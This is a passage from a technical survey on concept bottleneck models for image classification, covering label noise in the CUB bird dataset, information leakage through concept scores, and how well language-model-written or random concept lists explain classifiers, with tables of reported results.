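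### Bottlenecks with 18, 27 and 36 concepts

When the concepts are part of the model, a longer list might also affect the model itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, tested this on RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten classes and 18 labelled attributes. They added up to 18 more attributes suggested by a language model, making versions with 18, 27 and 36 concepts. They compared an ordinary classifier with a concept bottleneck model built on the same kind of network.

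They produced altered pictures by switching randomly chosen concepts on or off in an image generator with its own layer of concepts, then counted how often each model's prediction changed. The table gives the results for ten switched concepts.

| Concepts in the list | Share of the list switched | Predictions changed, ordinary classifier | Predictions changed, bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
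| 18 | 56% | 5.79% | 5.74% |
| 27 | 37% | 9.42% | 9.29% |
| 36 | 28% | 2.65% | 3.11% |

Neither model became steadily more or less stable as the concept list grew. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck model can remain stable when redundant concepts change, but that concepts that are correlated or vary in usefulness can make it less stable.

The ordinary classifier serves as a control because it has no concept list. Its results rose and fell almost exactly as the bottleneck model's did, so most of the variation probably comes from the altered pictures. Switching ten concepts also changes over half of an 18-concept list but only slightly more than a quarter of a 36-concept one. The differences between the two models, at most half a percentage point, are a better guide to the bottleneck's effect. The test measured only whether predictions stayed the same, so the explanations may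 have changed.

### Short explanations from long lists

An analyst can ease the conflict between readability and faithfulness by separating the list that a method searches from the list that a person reads. Network Dissection searches about 1,200 concepts and shows one. The user study supports limiting only the list that a person reads. Very short labels can lead to errors such as labeling a sports-field neuron "bullring". Longer labels reduce such errors but don't eliminate them. Even with up to ten concepts, the average overlap was only 0.099, so about 90% of the pixels in the two regions combined were outside the match.

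Searching a longer list also makes chance matches more likely. For a concept as common as "dog" in ADE20k, the bound from Yan and colleagues allowed an AUC error of up to 0.23 when the search covered 1,200 words. With 15 billion formulas of the same frequency, the bound rises to 0.37, about three-quarters of the distance between guessing (0.5) and a perfect score (1). The real error is probably smaller, because the bound is for the worst case and many of the 15 billion candidates are near-duplicates. An analyst can estimate the error by choosing a label on half of the pictures and scoring it on the other half.

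## Label errors and hard-to-learn concepts in bottleneck models

Labelling errors in the images used for Network Dissection make its explanation of a network less accurate but don't change the network. A concept bottleneck model is trained on concept labels, so errors in them change the model itself. They affect which concepts it predicts, how it combines those concepts into an answer, and what happens when a user corrects one.

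Most of the evidence comes from Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), the photographs Koh and colleagues used for their bird task. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) checked 123 papers on bottleneck models published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB. They also described the dataset's concept labels as noisy and partly missing.

### Two sets of labels for the same birds

CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, a single worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, marked 312 attributes as present or absent and rated their certainty in each judgement. Koh and colleagues replaced these judgements with a majority vote within each species. They kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had, because a model would see too few positive examples of the others to learn them. Every photograph of a species therefore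 has the same 112 labels, even if it shows only the bird's head.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares the voted labels with the workers' original ones. The two sets agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Agreement is 84% among the judgements that workers called definite, so the workers' uncertainty explains little of the disagreement.

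An agreement of 82% is less impressive than it sounds. The 112 attributes fall into 28 groups of alternatives, such as the possible wing colours. If every bird had one attribute from each group, 84 of its labels would be "absent", and someone could get 75% of the labels right by marking every attribute absent.

Some disagreements arise because a part is hidden, such as a bird's legs behind a branch. Others reflect real differences within a species, for example between males and females, that are lost in the vote. Some workers also made mistakes, such as marking tail attributes in a photograph that shows only a head. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker reported an attribute that is absent in the voted label.

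Voted labels can make an accurate description count as an error. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that training on voted labels steered models towards predicting black for the white-bellied birds too, which helped the models identify the species correctly. A user who truthfully corrected "black" to "white" could make the model misidentify the bird.

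Hidden body parts cause a similar problem. Researchers who simulate corrections on CUB often set an attribute to zero if the part is not visible. When Shin and colleagues did this for photographs where the model had already predicted every concept correctly, the species error rose more than sevenfold. The model had been trained on labels that mark a black tern as having black wings whether or not the photograph shows them.

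### What 95% concept accuracy means

Bottleneck models trained on the voted labels predict about 95% of them correctly. A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would match only 82%. To do much better, a model has to predict attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph, which it can do by recognising the species first. Saralajew and colleagues treat 82% as the upper limit for a faithful concept predictor. This limit is slightly too low, because the workers made mistakes and a more careful observer might agree with the vote more often, though even that observer could not see legs hidden behind a branch.

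They also measured how well the attributes predict the species by training classifiers on the workers' labels for each photograph, without the photograph itself. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Published bottleneck models exceed 70% accuracy. The same test would be pointless with the voted labels, because each species has a unique pattern of them and a lookup table would always be right.

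The gap between 37.5% and 70% doesn't prove that the published models ignore their concepts, because the workers' labels contain errors and a yes-or-no label for "curved beak" omits how curved the beak is. The classifiers also had only about 24 training photographs per species. Saralajew and colleagues therefore call 37.5% the centre of a "reference band" rather than a ceiling, though accuracy far above the band still needs an explanation.

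### How information leaks through concept scores

One explanation is *leakage*, where concept scores carry information about the answer beyond what the concepts mean. Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens using a single concept, "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so the concept can't separate them. But concept scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1. If the model gives crows 0.91 and ravens 0.97, its second half can tell them apart perfectly, while the user sees "black wings" both times.

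Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed separate measures for leakage about the answer and leakage about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines both with mutual information, *I*(*A*; *B*), which is how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. Let *C*<sub>i</sub> be the true label for concept *i*, *Ĉ*<sub>i</sub> the model's representation of it, and *Y* the answer. The representation leaks information about the answer, or about another concept *C*<sub>j</sub>, if

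$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)\qquad\text{or}\qquad I(\hat{C}_i;C_j)>I(C_i;C_j).$$

If crows and ravens are equally common, the true label "black wings" provides no information about which bird it is, while the score provides one bit, which is enough to identify the bird.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would stop this leak, but it is less effective on CUB because the 112 voted attributes can still identify the species after rounding.

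Saralajew and colleagues looked for leakage in two designs, a bottleneck model trained jointly on concepts and species, and a *concept embedding model*. The latter computes a list of numbers for each concept and passes these lists to its second half, but displays only one score per concept. For each model, they trained a linear probe to predict the species from the displayed scores alone.

| Model | Training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
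|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | Voted | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding | Voted | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | Per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding | Per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The displayed scores leave 7 to 15 percentage points of the concept embedding model's accuracy unexplained. A probe on the hidden lists recovered nearly all of it, so a user who read all 112 scores would still miss part of what the prediction depends on. The joint bottleneck's gaps are smaller and may only reflect differences in how Saralajew and colleagues trained the probe and the model.

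The joint bottleneck trained on per-photograph labels was poor at recognising the workers' attributes, with an AUC of 64%. Yet after rounding, its scores predicted the species correctly 52.1% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the workers' own labels. The scores may carry information about the species from elsewhere in the photograph. The model also learned from thousands of workers' judgements, so its scores may average out some individual mistakes. The probe can't distinguish between these explanations.

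### Smaller patches and stand-ins

To find where the extra information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each concept score could use. They compared ResNet50, whose features can draw on the whole photograph, with BagNet, which processes small square patches separately. A concept's score was its best match in any patch. They trained these models only to predict the voted attributes, then fitted a linear probe to predict the species from the scores.

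| Network | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, whole picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches, also trained on species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

The images are 224 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the area. Restricting the network to such patches reduced species accuracy from 72% to 43%, close to the reference band. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ResNet50's scores comes from outside a local patch.

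However, concept accuracy also fell. With voted labels, perfect concept scores would identify every species, so any loss of concept accuracy should also reduce species accuracy. A small patch can miss the shape of a wing, which is a legitimate reason for a lower score. The drop from 72% to 43% therefore reflects both less leakage and poorer concept recognition, and replacing the network may have had other effects.

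The last row of the table is clearer evidence of leakage. Adding species to the training lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%, but the concept scores became more informative about species, and species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%.

BagNet also lets researchers check where in an image each concept score peaks. Saralajew and colleagues compared the peaks with the body-part positions marked in CUB and counted a peak as a hit if it fell within about 34 pixels of the correct part. They trained the same network once on the voted labels and once on the workers' labels.

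| Part named by the concept | Hits, voted labels | Hits, per-photograph labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With voted labels, the model's scores for wing and tail concepts responded to the head. A bird's head is a good guide to its species, and the species determines every voted label, so a model can predict "yellow wings" from the head alone. Since only the labels changed, this comparison is the audit's best evidence that labels affect what a concept score responds to.

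Per-photograph labels reduced the problem but didn't solve it. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues compared concepts that differ only in the part they name, such as the same colour on two parts. They checked whether each concept's score peaked closer to its own part than to the other. The model with voted labels passed 52% of the time and the model with per-photograph labels passed 57%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

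They then blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. If a score for "black wing" depends on the wing, it should drop. In the concept embedding model, scores fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so a user would have seen a different bird with almost the same list of attributes, and the scores would not have shown why the answer changed. The small drop doesn't prove that the model didn't use the part, because a score very close to 1 can stay almost the same even when the calculation behind it changes a lot.

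### Adding errors on purpose

The audit examines label errors already in CUB. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, added errors at controlled rates. They flipped each concept label with a fixed probability between 10% and 40%, changed the species labels at the same rate, and then trained the two halves of a bottleneck model independently.

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
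|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Concept accuracy fell by 11 points and species accuracy by 70. One reason is that the second half of the model predicts the species from many concepts at once. At 96.5% concept accuracy, about four of a bird's 112 concepts are wrong, and at 85.4% about 16 are. Flipping only the concept labels did nearly as much damage as flipping both concept and species labels.

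The last column shows that label errors also damaged the second half of the model. Independent training fits this half to the recorded concept labels, so it learns the wrong connections between attributes and species from flipped labels. With 40% of labels flipped, a user who corrected all 112 concepts would still get a worse result than the clean model gives without any corrections.

Park and colleagues also used a concept alignment score, which measures how well a model's internal representations match the true concepts. Like accuracy, the score fell as label noise increased, from 84.3% with clean labels to 71.8% at 20% noise and 58.4% at 40%.

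Forty per cent noise is extreme, since at 50% the labels would be random. The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. On a second dataset, with 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes, 20% noise lowered accuracy only from 86.5% to 82.3%, although 40% noise lowered it to 41.9%.

The 0% row already contains the disagreements found in the audit, because this experiment treats the voted labels as clean. The 20% row therefore doesn't estimate the harm done by CUB's real label errors, even though the two label sets disagree on 18% of pairs. Real errors also follow patterns, such as missing legs in photographs of swimming birds. Park and colleagues tried two structured kinds of noise, including errors confined to groups such as wing colour, and found broadly similar damage.

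The added errors reduced accuracy much more for some concepts than for others. About 23% of concepts lost more accuracy than average, and Park and colleagues call these "susceptible". At 40% noise, accuracy was 39.6% for susceptible concepts and 98.6% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all susceptible.

Park and colleagues suggest that the susceptible 23% of concepts are more ambiguous. But their 39.6% accuracy is below the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no label, which points to a consistent bias. A bird has roughly a quarter of the listed attributes, so the susceptible concepts may be the attributes that its species has. A model trained on noisy labels could drift towards predicting "absent", which is the correct label for most attributes but not for these.

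### Repairing a model trained on noisy labels

Park and colleagues propose a remedy with two parts. The first is *sharpness-aware minimisation*, a training method that looks for weights *w* at which the error ℓ stays low even if every small change ε to the weights is considered:

$$\min_{w}\max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho}\ell(w+\varepsilon).$$

The number ρ limits the size of the change. Solutions of this kind tend to depend less on individual mislabelled examples. In the second part, a user corrects the model, starting with the concepts whose scores are closest to 0.5 because those predictions are the least certain.

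| Training | Ten concepts corrected | Species accuracy, clean labels | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | At random | 76.8% | 62.1% | 6.3% |
| Standard | Most uncertain | 87.0% | 82.0% | 10.7% |
| Sharpness-aware | At random | 81.1% | 65.6% | 7.1% |
| Sharpness-aware | Most uncertain | 90.9% | 85.1% | 12.4% |

At 20% noise, choosing the right concepts to correct adds about 20 points and the new training method adds about three. At 40%, neither helps much. These figures assume that the user always corrects a concept to its recorded value. Park and colleagues found that when some corrections were wrong, models trained on noisy labels lost more accuracy than those trained on clean labels.

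When concept labels are noisy, joint training preserves much of a model's accuracy at identifying species but makes its explanations close to worthless. At 40% noise, a jointly trained model still identified 50.1% of the birds, compared with 4.0% for the independently trained one, but its concept accuracy dropped to 57.3%, compared with 85.4%. Joint training also rewards correct species predictions, so when the concept labels are unreliable, the concept scores can encode whatever helps predict the species.

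### Concepts that are harder to learn than the answer

A model may be unable to recognise a concept even when the concept's labels are correct. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how well networks learn concepts with how well they learn the answers those concepts are supposed to explain. They measured the first by fitting a linear classifier for each concept to features from a ResNet18 trained on general photographs, and the second by the accuracy of the model being explained.

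They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier scores pictures with a concept above those without it. They normalised the results as if every concept were as rare as a typical class, because rare concepts naturally get lower values.

| Probe dataset | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden, explaining 365 kinds of scene | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB, explaining 200 bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

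The pattern also appeared in individual explanations. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts used to explain it ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". All ten scenes Ramaswamy and colleagues examined had at least one explanatory concept that was harder to learn than the scene. They argue that explanations should use only concepts easier to learn than the class, since a network that can barely recognise a bathtub is unlikely to use bathtubs to identify bathrooms.

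This argument has some merit, but the medians make the concepts look less learnable than they are. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the pictures with a concept and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If a quarter of all the pictures contain the concept, 73% of the flagged pictures contain it. If only one in 200 does, as in the normalised CUB figures, the share falls to 4%, even though the detector is equally good.

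The comparison also favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, whereas each concept got only a linear classifier on features learned for another purpose. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference when they used features from a scene classifier, which partly answers this objection for scenes. For birds, the training seems to matter a great deal, since the ResNet50 that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the 112 voted attributes recognised them with an AUC of 92.9%.

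A model can use concepts that are individually harder to learn than its answer. For example, if a model has nine independent clues to whether a room is a bathroom, each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time. The answer is then easier to get right than any single clue, even though it depends only on the clues.

An experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues shows an extreme case. They generated pictures of two kinds of fictional robot with different body parts, using a known rule to decide which kind each robot was. One relevant concept was whether the robot had knees. The bottleneck model detected knees no better than chance, but the second half of the model still gave them a substantial weight. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. Forcing the weight on knees to zero made the model more accurate before corrections, but corrections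 then added only one or two percentage points.

So the prediction depended on the knee score, although that score contained no information about the robot's knees. If a detector performs at chance, its score gives the model no information from the picture about that concept. We can't conclude the same when a concept is merely harder to learn than the answer. The model may also infer the concept from the answer. In CUB, for example, a model can recognise the species from the head and infer the wing colour from the species. A low learnability score is therefore a good reason to test a concept by changing it, but not enough to rule it out.

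### When leakage helps

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers have been too quick to treat leakage as a defect. If a list of animal concepts omits "scales", a model restricted to that list will struggle to identify reptiles. In practice, most lists omit something, so the designer has to accept a less accurate model or let information reach the answer by another route.

The paper calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Let *X* be the input, *C* the true concepts, and *R* the part of the model's representation that is left over after removing the concepts. The first condition is that *R* contains the information about the answer that the concepts lack:

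$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C).$$

The second is that information about each listed concept stays in a separate part, so a user can change the concept without disturbing the rest. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the error in the answer when all the listed concepts are set to their true values. The model can reduce this error by using the concepts it is given and storing only the missing information elsewhere.

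To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck model, which has very little leakage, identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units identified 73.3%. The two models recognised the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 93.9% and 93.7%, and the hybrid also responded well to corrections. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five largest weights, compared with 4.5 for two copies of the ordinary bottleneck. Without the extra training term, the hybrid shared only 2.0 with the bottleneck model.

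These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they are weaker evidence that the leaky model is equally interpretable. The AUCs use the voted labels, so a model that predicts wing colour from the head would still score well. The hybrid's 500 unnamed units account for most of its 26-point advantage, which its list of concepts does not explain. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but points out that the less accurate model's concepts can't explain the extra cases the hybrid gets right either.

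The robot experiment tests leakage under harder conditions. Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the concept "pointy feet" with six specific foot types that appeared in the training pictures. In the test, 40% of the robots had foot types not on the list. Before any concepts were corrected, an ordinary bottleneck model was right 77.6% of the time and a concept embedding model 85.8%, so leakage clearly helped. But even with every concept corrected, neither model beat an ordinary network's 88%. The concept embedding model's hidden lists of numbers contained the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form its second half had not learned to use.

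Leakage can also cause corrections to lower accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on concepts that a vision-language model had labelled, then replaced the ordinary bottleneck's scores with the same scores rounded to yes or no. This corrected no errors, but it lowered accuracy by about as much as entering the true labels did. The model had relied on the exact values of the scores, which any correction erased.

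Whether a model needs leakage to classify species in CUB depends on which labels are used. Espinosa Zarlenga describes the full list of 112 concepts as complete, because each species has its own pattern of voted labels. Saralajew and colleagues call the same list incomplete, because the attributes that workers saw in each photograph identify the species only 37.5% of the time. Each description is correct for the labels it refers to. Since the voted labels encode the species, a model can predict them without detecting the attributes they name.

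## Why accuracy cannot choose between concept lists

Few datasets come with concept labels as CUB does, because people have to agree on a list of concepts and then label thousands of pictures. Researchers now often have a language model write the concepts and a model trained on pictures and text label them. A new list takes minutes to produce, so an analyst can easily have several for one classifier. Analysts usually compare lists by the accuracy of the models built on them. But models built on lists of random phrases can also predict well, so high accuracy doesn't show that the concepts describe what the classifier responds to.

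### Lists written by language models

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, introduced LaBo, a method that needs no human concept labels. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, write 500 sentences describing each class. A second language model split the sentences into short phrases, such as "brown head with white stripes" for sparrows, and a text search removed the class names.

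To find out which pictures show such a head, LaBo uses CLIP, another OpenAI model, trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text. CLIP turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers of the same length, and the dot product of the lists is large when the text fits the picture. LaBo uses this dot product as the concept score, and a linear classifier predicts the class from all the scores.

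LaBo keeps only a fixed number of phrases per class. Its selection rule rewards variety, and it also rewards phrases that separate the classes. Let *s*(*y*|*c*) be class *y*'s share of phrase *c*'s total similarity to all the classes. The phrase's discriminability is

$$D(c)=\sum_y s(y\mid c)\,\log s(y\mid c).$$

This score is highest, at zero, when all of a phrase's similarity belongs to a single class. The formula doesn't require the phrase to describe anything visible, but people who reviewed the resulting lists judged them largely visual and factual. With full training data, LaBo averaged 85.7% accuracy on 11 datasets, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier that used CLIP's numbers directly.

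*Label-free* bottleneck models use a similar method. For each class, a language model lists the features that matter for recognising it, the things often seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. A filter drops long phrases, near-duplicates and phrases too similar to a class name. The designer then trains a layer of the bottleneck model to reproduce CLIP's scores for the remaining phrases.

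These filters let through some odd concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) examined published lists for CUB, all already filtered, and found "loud, rasping voice", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse" among the concepts for identifying birds in photographs.

CLIP returns a score for any phrase, even "rasping voice", which no photograph can show. If the texts in CLIP's training data often mentioned harsh calls next to pictures of crows, the phrase would score highly for birds that look like crows. That score could help the classifier, but a user reading the explanation would wrongly conclude that the model had recognised a sound.

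The lists also change from one run to the next. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the same language model and prompts to generate five concept lists for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. For each pair of lists, they matched concepts that a text model rated as close in meaning, then divided the number of matches by the number of distinct concepts in the two lists combined. The average over the ten pairs was 0.48, which means that about 65% of the concepts in one list have a counterpart in the other if the lists are equally long. Two analysts who follow the same procedure would therefore explain the same classifier in partly different terms.

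### Machine labels and expert labels

A sensible concept list can still come with bad labels. To study the labels separately, Debole and colleagues kept the human-written concept lists of three datasets but had three models do the labelling: CLIP; Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around whatever a text describes; and LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts pictures. They measured *precision*, the share of a model's labels that were right, and *recall*, the share of the correct labels the model found. They averaged each measure over the possible values of a label.

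On CUB, Grounding DINO reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90, and LLaVA reached 0.92 and 0.66. On photographs of celebrities, with concepts such as "eyeglasses" and "wavy hair", LLaVA was the best labeller, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. Results were worst on computer-drawn scenes of coloured shapes, where the best labeller, CLIP, reached only 0.32 and 0.30. The word "red" surely appeared in these models' training data, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial style of the pictures caused the errors.

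The good results on birds need some caution because the prompt gave LLaVA the name of the class before asking about each concept, so it could answer from what it had learned about the species in training. If the human labels were CUB's usual ones, which are set by majority vote within each class, a labeller could do well on this comparison without using the picture.

Debole and colleagues then trained bottleneck models on each kind of label. In each table cell, the first number is the model's F<sub>1</sub> score for predicting the answer. This score combines precision and recall, and is 1 for a perfect model. The second number measures how well the model predicts the human concept labels.

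| Source of concept labels | Coloured shapes | Celebrities | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.95, 0.75 | 0.69, 0.91 |
| CLIP (label-free model) | 0.96, 0.31 | 0.99, 0.41 | 0.68, 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52, 0.24 | 0.98, 0.32 | 0.60, 0.79 |
| LLaVA | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.95, 0.51 | 0.66, 0.43 |

The label-free model is nearly as accurate as the human-labelled one at finding a red pill among the shapes and at naming a bird, and it is more accurate at predicting a celebrity's recorded gender. But its concepts are much worse on all three tasks. A designer who compared only accuracy would see no reason to pay for human labels.

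Debole and colleagues describe the second number as an AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5. If that is right, most of the machine-labelled models would be worse than guessing at recognising concepts, which is hard to believe for so many concepts at once. The values would make more sense as areas under a precision–recall curve, where guessing gives a score equal to the share of pictures that have the concept. For the shapes, that share averages 5 in 42, or 12%. The human-labelled models score much higher on either reading, but the exact values are hard to interpret.

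Shi and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they changed only how the training treats missing labels. They used the object detector OWLv2 to label the images in ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes. To save work, they checked each image only for the concepts listed for its class. They then trained one version of their model with all the other concepts treated as absent, and another with them treated as unknown.

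The two versions were right 81.9% and 81.4% of the time, but the second gave high scores to an average of 106 more of the unchecked concepts per picture. When Shi and colleagues deleted the unchecked concepts from that version, its accuracy fell only from 81.4% to 80.9%, yet 31% of its predictions changed. In a sample that people checked by hand, 73% of the unchecked concepts with high scores were in the picture. The first version had therefore learned to mark many concepts as absent when they were present, and this did not lower its accuracy.

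Detectors also have trouble with concepts that describe a relation. Shi and colleagues made 236 pairs of phrases, such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee", with only one phrase in each pair fitting the picture. OWLv2 picked the right phrase 54% of the time and accepted 97% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o, a larger model, picked the right phrase 83% of the time, but it had helped write the phrases. A bottleneck model trained on OWLv2's labels could therefore have a concept named "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" that responds to any dog with a frisbee.

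### Random phrases as a baseline

The usual measure of whether a list is good enough is the *completeness score*, which Yeh, Kim and colleagues introduced in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). It compares the accuracy that is possible from the concept scores alone with the accuracy of the whole network. Let *c*(*x*) be the concept scores for picture *x*. A learned function *g* turns them back into activations, and *h*, the rest of the network, predicts the class from these. If *A* stands for accuracy, *f* for the original network and *a*<sub>0</sub> for the accuracy of guessing, the score is

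$$\eta=\frac{\max_g A\big(h(g(c(x)))\big)-a_0}{A\big(f(x)\big)-a_0}.$$

A score of 1 means the concepts retain everything the network needs for its accuracy, and 0 means they are no better than guessing. The formula does not use the concepts' names.

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, tested how much the names matter by replacing the concepts in a CLIP-based bottleneck model with random phrases from an English dictionary. They compared the result with that from LaBo's chosen phrases. The version of CLIP they used describes each picture with 512 numbers, and a linear classifier trained on all 512 served as the reference. The last two columns show the completeness formula applied to their results, with that classifier in place of the original network.

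| Task | Phrases | Random phrases | LaBo | All 512 numbers | Completeness, random | Completeness, LaBo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 101 human actions (UCF-101) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 200 kinds of object (TinyImageNet) | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
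| 200 bird species (CUB) | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% | 0.73 | 0.91 |

Choosing relevant phrases raised accuracy by less than three percentage points on three of the five tasks. An Yan and colleagues had reported in 2023 that random concepts can keep accuracy high when there are enough of them. So if a list of 60 phrases about everyday objects reaches 91% accuracy, that is almost no evidence that the phrases describe what the classifier responds to.

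Bird classification is an exception, with a gap of 13 points. Telling 200 species apart depends on small differences, and dictionary phrases probably capture few of them. A short list can noticeably lower accuracy on a difficult task, so low accuracy is still a reason to reject a list.

The effect of relevance on accuracy also depends on the length of the list. Shi and colleagues trained models on the concepts they ranked as most important in their own list of 370 bird concepts, and on random selections from the same list. With 50 concepts, models were right 38.6% of the time using the ranked selection and 10.9% using the random one. With 200 concepts, the ranked selection gave 60.2% and the random one 65.5%. Shi and colleagues think the random selection did better at this length because larger random selections left fewer pictures without any labelled concept. An analyst who used accuracy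 to decide which selection describes birds better would therefore reach a different answer with 50 concepts than with 200.

### Common words, machine-written lists and verbs

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared a general concept list with one that a language model had written for the task. The general list contained the 20,000 most common English words, minus those too close to the class names. They built bottleneck models from four ImageNet classifiers, and all four were more accurate with the general list, by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. For one classifier, accuracy was 79.3% with the general list and 76.4% with the task-specific list.

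Their method makes it possible to see why. It first learns to map a picture's features into the space of a text model, giving a vector *f*. Let each row of *C* be the text vector of a concept, and each row of *U* the text vector of a class name. The concept scores are *fC*<sup>T</sup>, and the similarity between concepts and class names supplies the weights, so the class scores are

$$S=fC^{\top}\,CU^{\top}=f\,(C^{\top}C)\,U^{\top}.$$

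If *C*<sup>T</sup>*C* were a multiple of the identity matrix, the concepts would cancel out and the model would choose the same class as without them. A long list of vectors spread evenly in all directions comes close to meeting this condition, whatever the words mean. The text vectors have 384 entries, and the general list had up to 20,000 words. Machine-written lists for ImageNet are usually shorter, and the one Shi and colleagues used had 4,751 concepts. Some of the general list's advantage may therefore come from its size.

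The list of common words, though more accurate, also gave some of the worse explanations. For the ImageNet class "drake", the male duck, its top concepts included "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text model associates the name with the musician Drake. For the parrot called African grey, they included "Ethiopian" and "purple". Sammani and colleagues report that such errors contribute only about 0.01% of the prediction score, and that "duck" also ranked highly for the drake. But they found the problem considerably less severe with a machine-written list made for ImageNet, the kind of list that had scored lower on accuracy.

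*Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) describes a bottleneck model that scores concepts in successive parts of a video and then uses the scores to classify the action. Knab and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same prompt five times to generate lists of concepts. The lists differed in length and content, but test accuracy changed only moderately from one to the next. The paper presents this as a sign of robustness, which it is for someone who only needs the predictions. But the five lists lead to different explanations, and accuracy gives little basis for choosing among them.

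Accuracy differed more clearly between lists of different kinds of words. On a dataset of 174 actions, such as putting one thing onto another, accuracy was 18.0% with a list of 60 nouns and 24.4% with a list of 135 verbs. Length alone can't explain the verbs' advantage, because nouns and verbs together reached only 22.1%. Accuracy was therefore useful for a coarse choice between words for objects and words for movements.

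Some concepts nearly repeated the class name, such as "brushing hair" for the class "brush hair". Users learn nothing from such a concept about how the model recognised the action. For one version of the model on a dataset of 51 actions, the top concept closely resembled the name of the predicted action in 59% of explanations. Knab and colleagues then removed every concept that was close to a class name and retrained. On three of four datasets, their model still beat a simpler bottleneck model that averages over the whole video, so its lead did not depend mainly on these concepts.

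### Three descriptions with the same predictions

A small example shows why accuracy often cannot distinguish between two concept lists. Suppose a model scores birds on two concepts, *b* for "curved beak" and *w* for "dark wings", and computes a hawk score of 2*b* + *w*. The table gives this description and two others.

| Description | First concept | Second concept | Hawk score |
|---|---|---|---|
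| Original | *b*, named "curved beak" | *w*, named "dark wings" | 2*b* + *w* |
| Swapped | *b*, named "dark wings" | *w*, named "curved beak" | 2*b* + *w* |
| Mixed | *u* = *b* + *w* | *v* = *b* − *w* | 1.5*u* + 0.5*v* |

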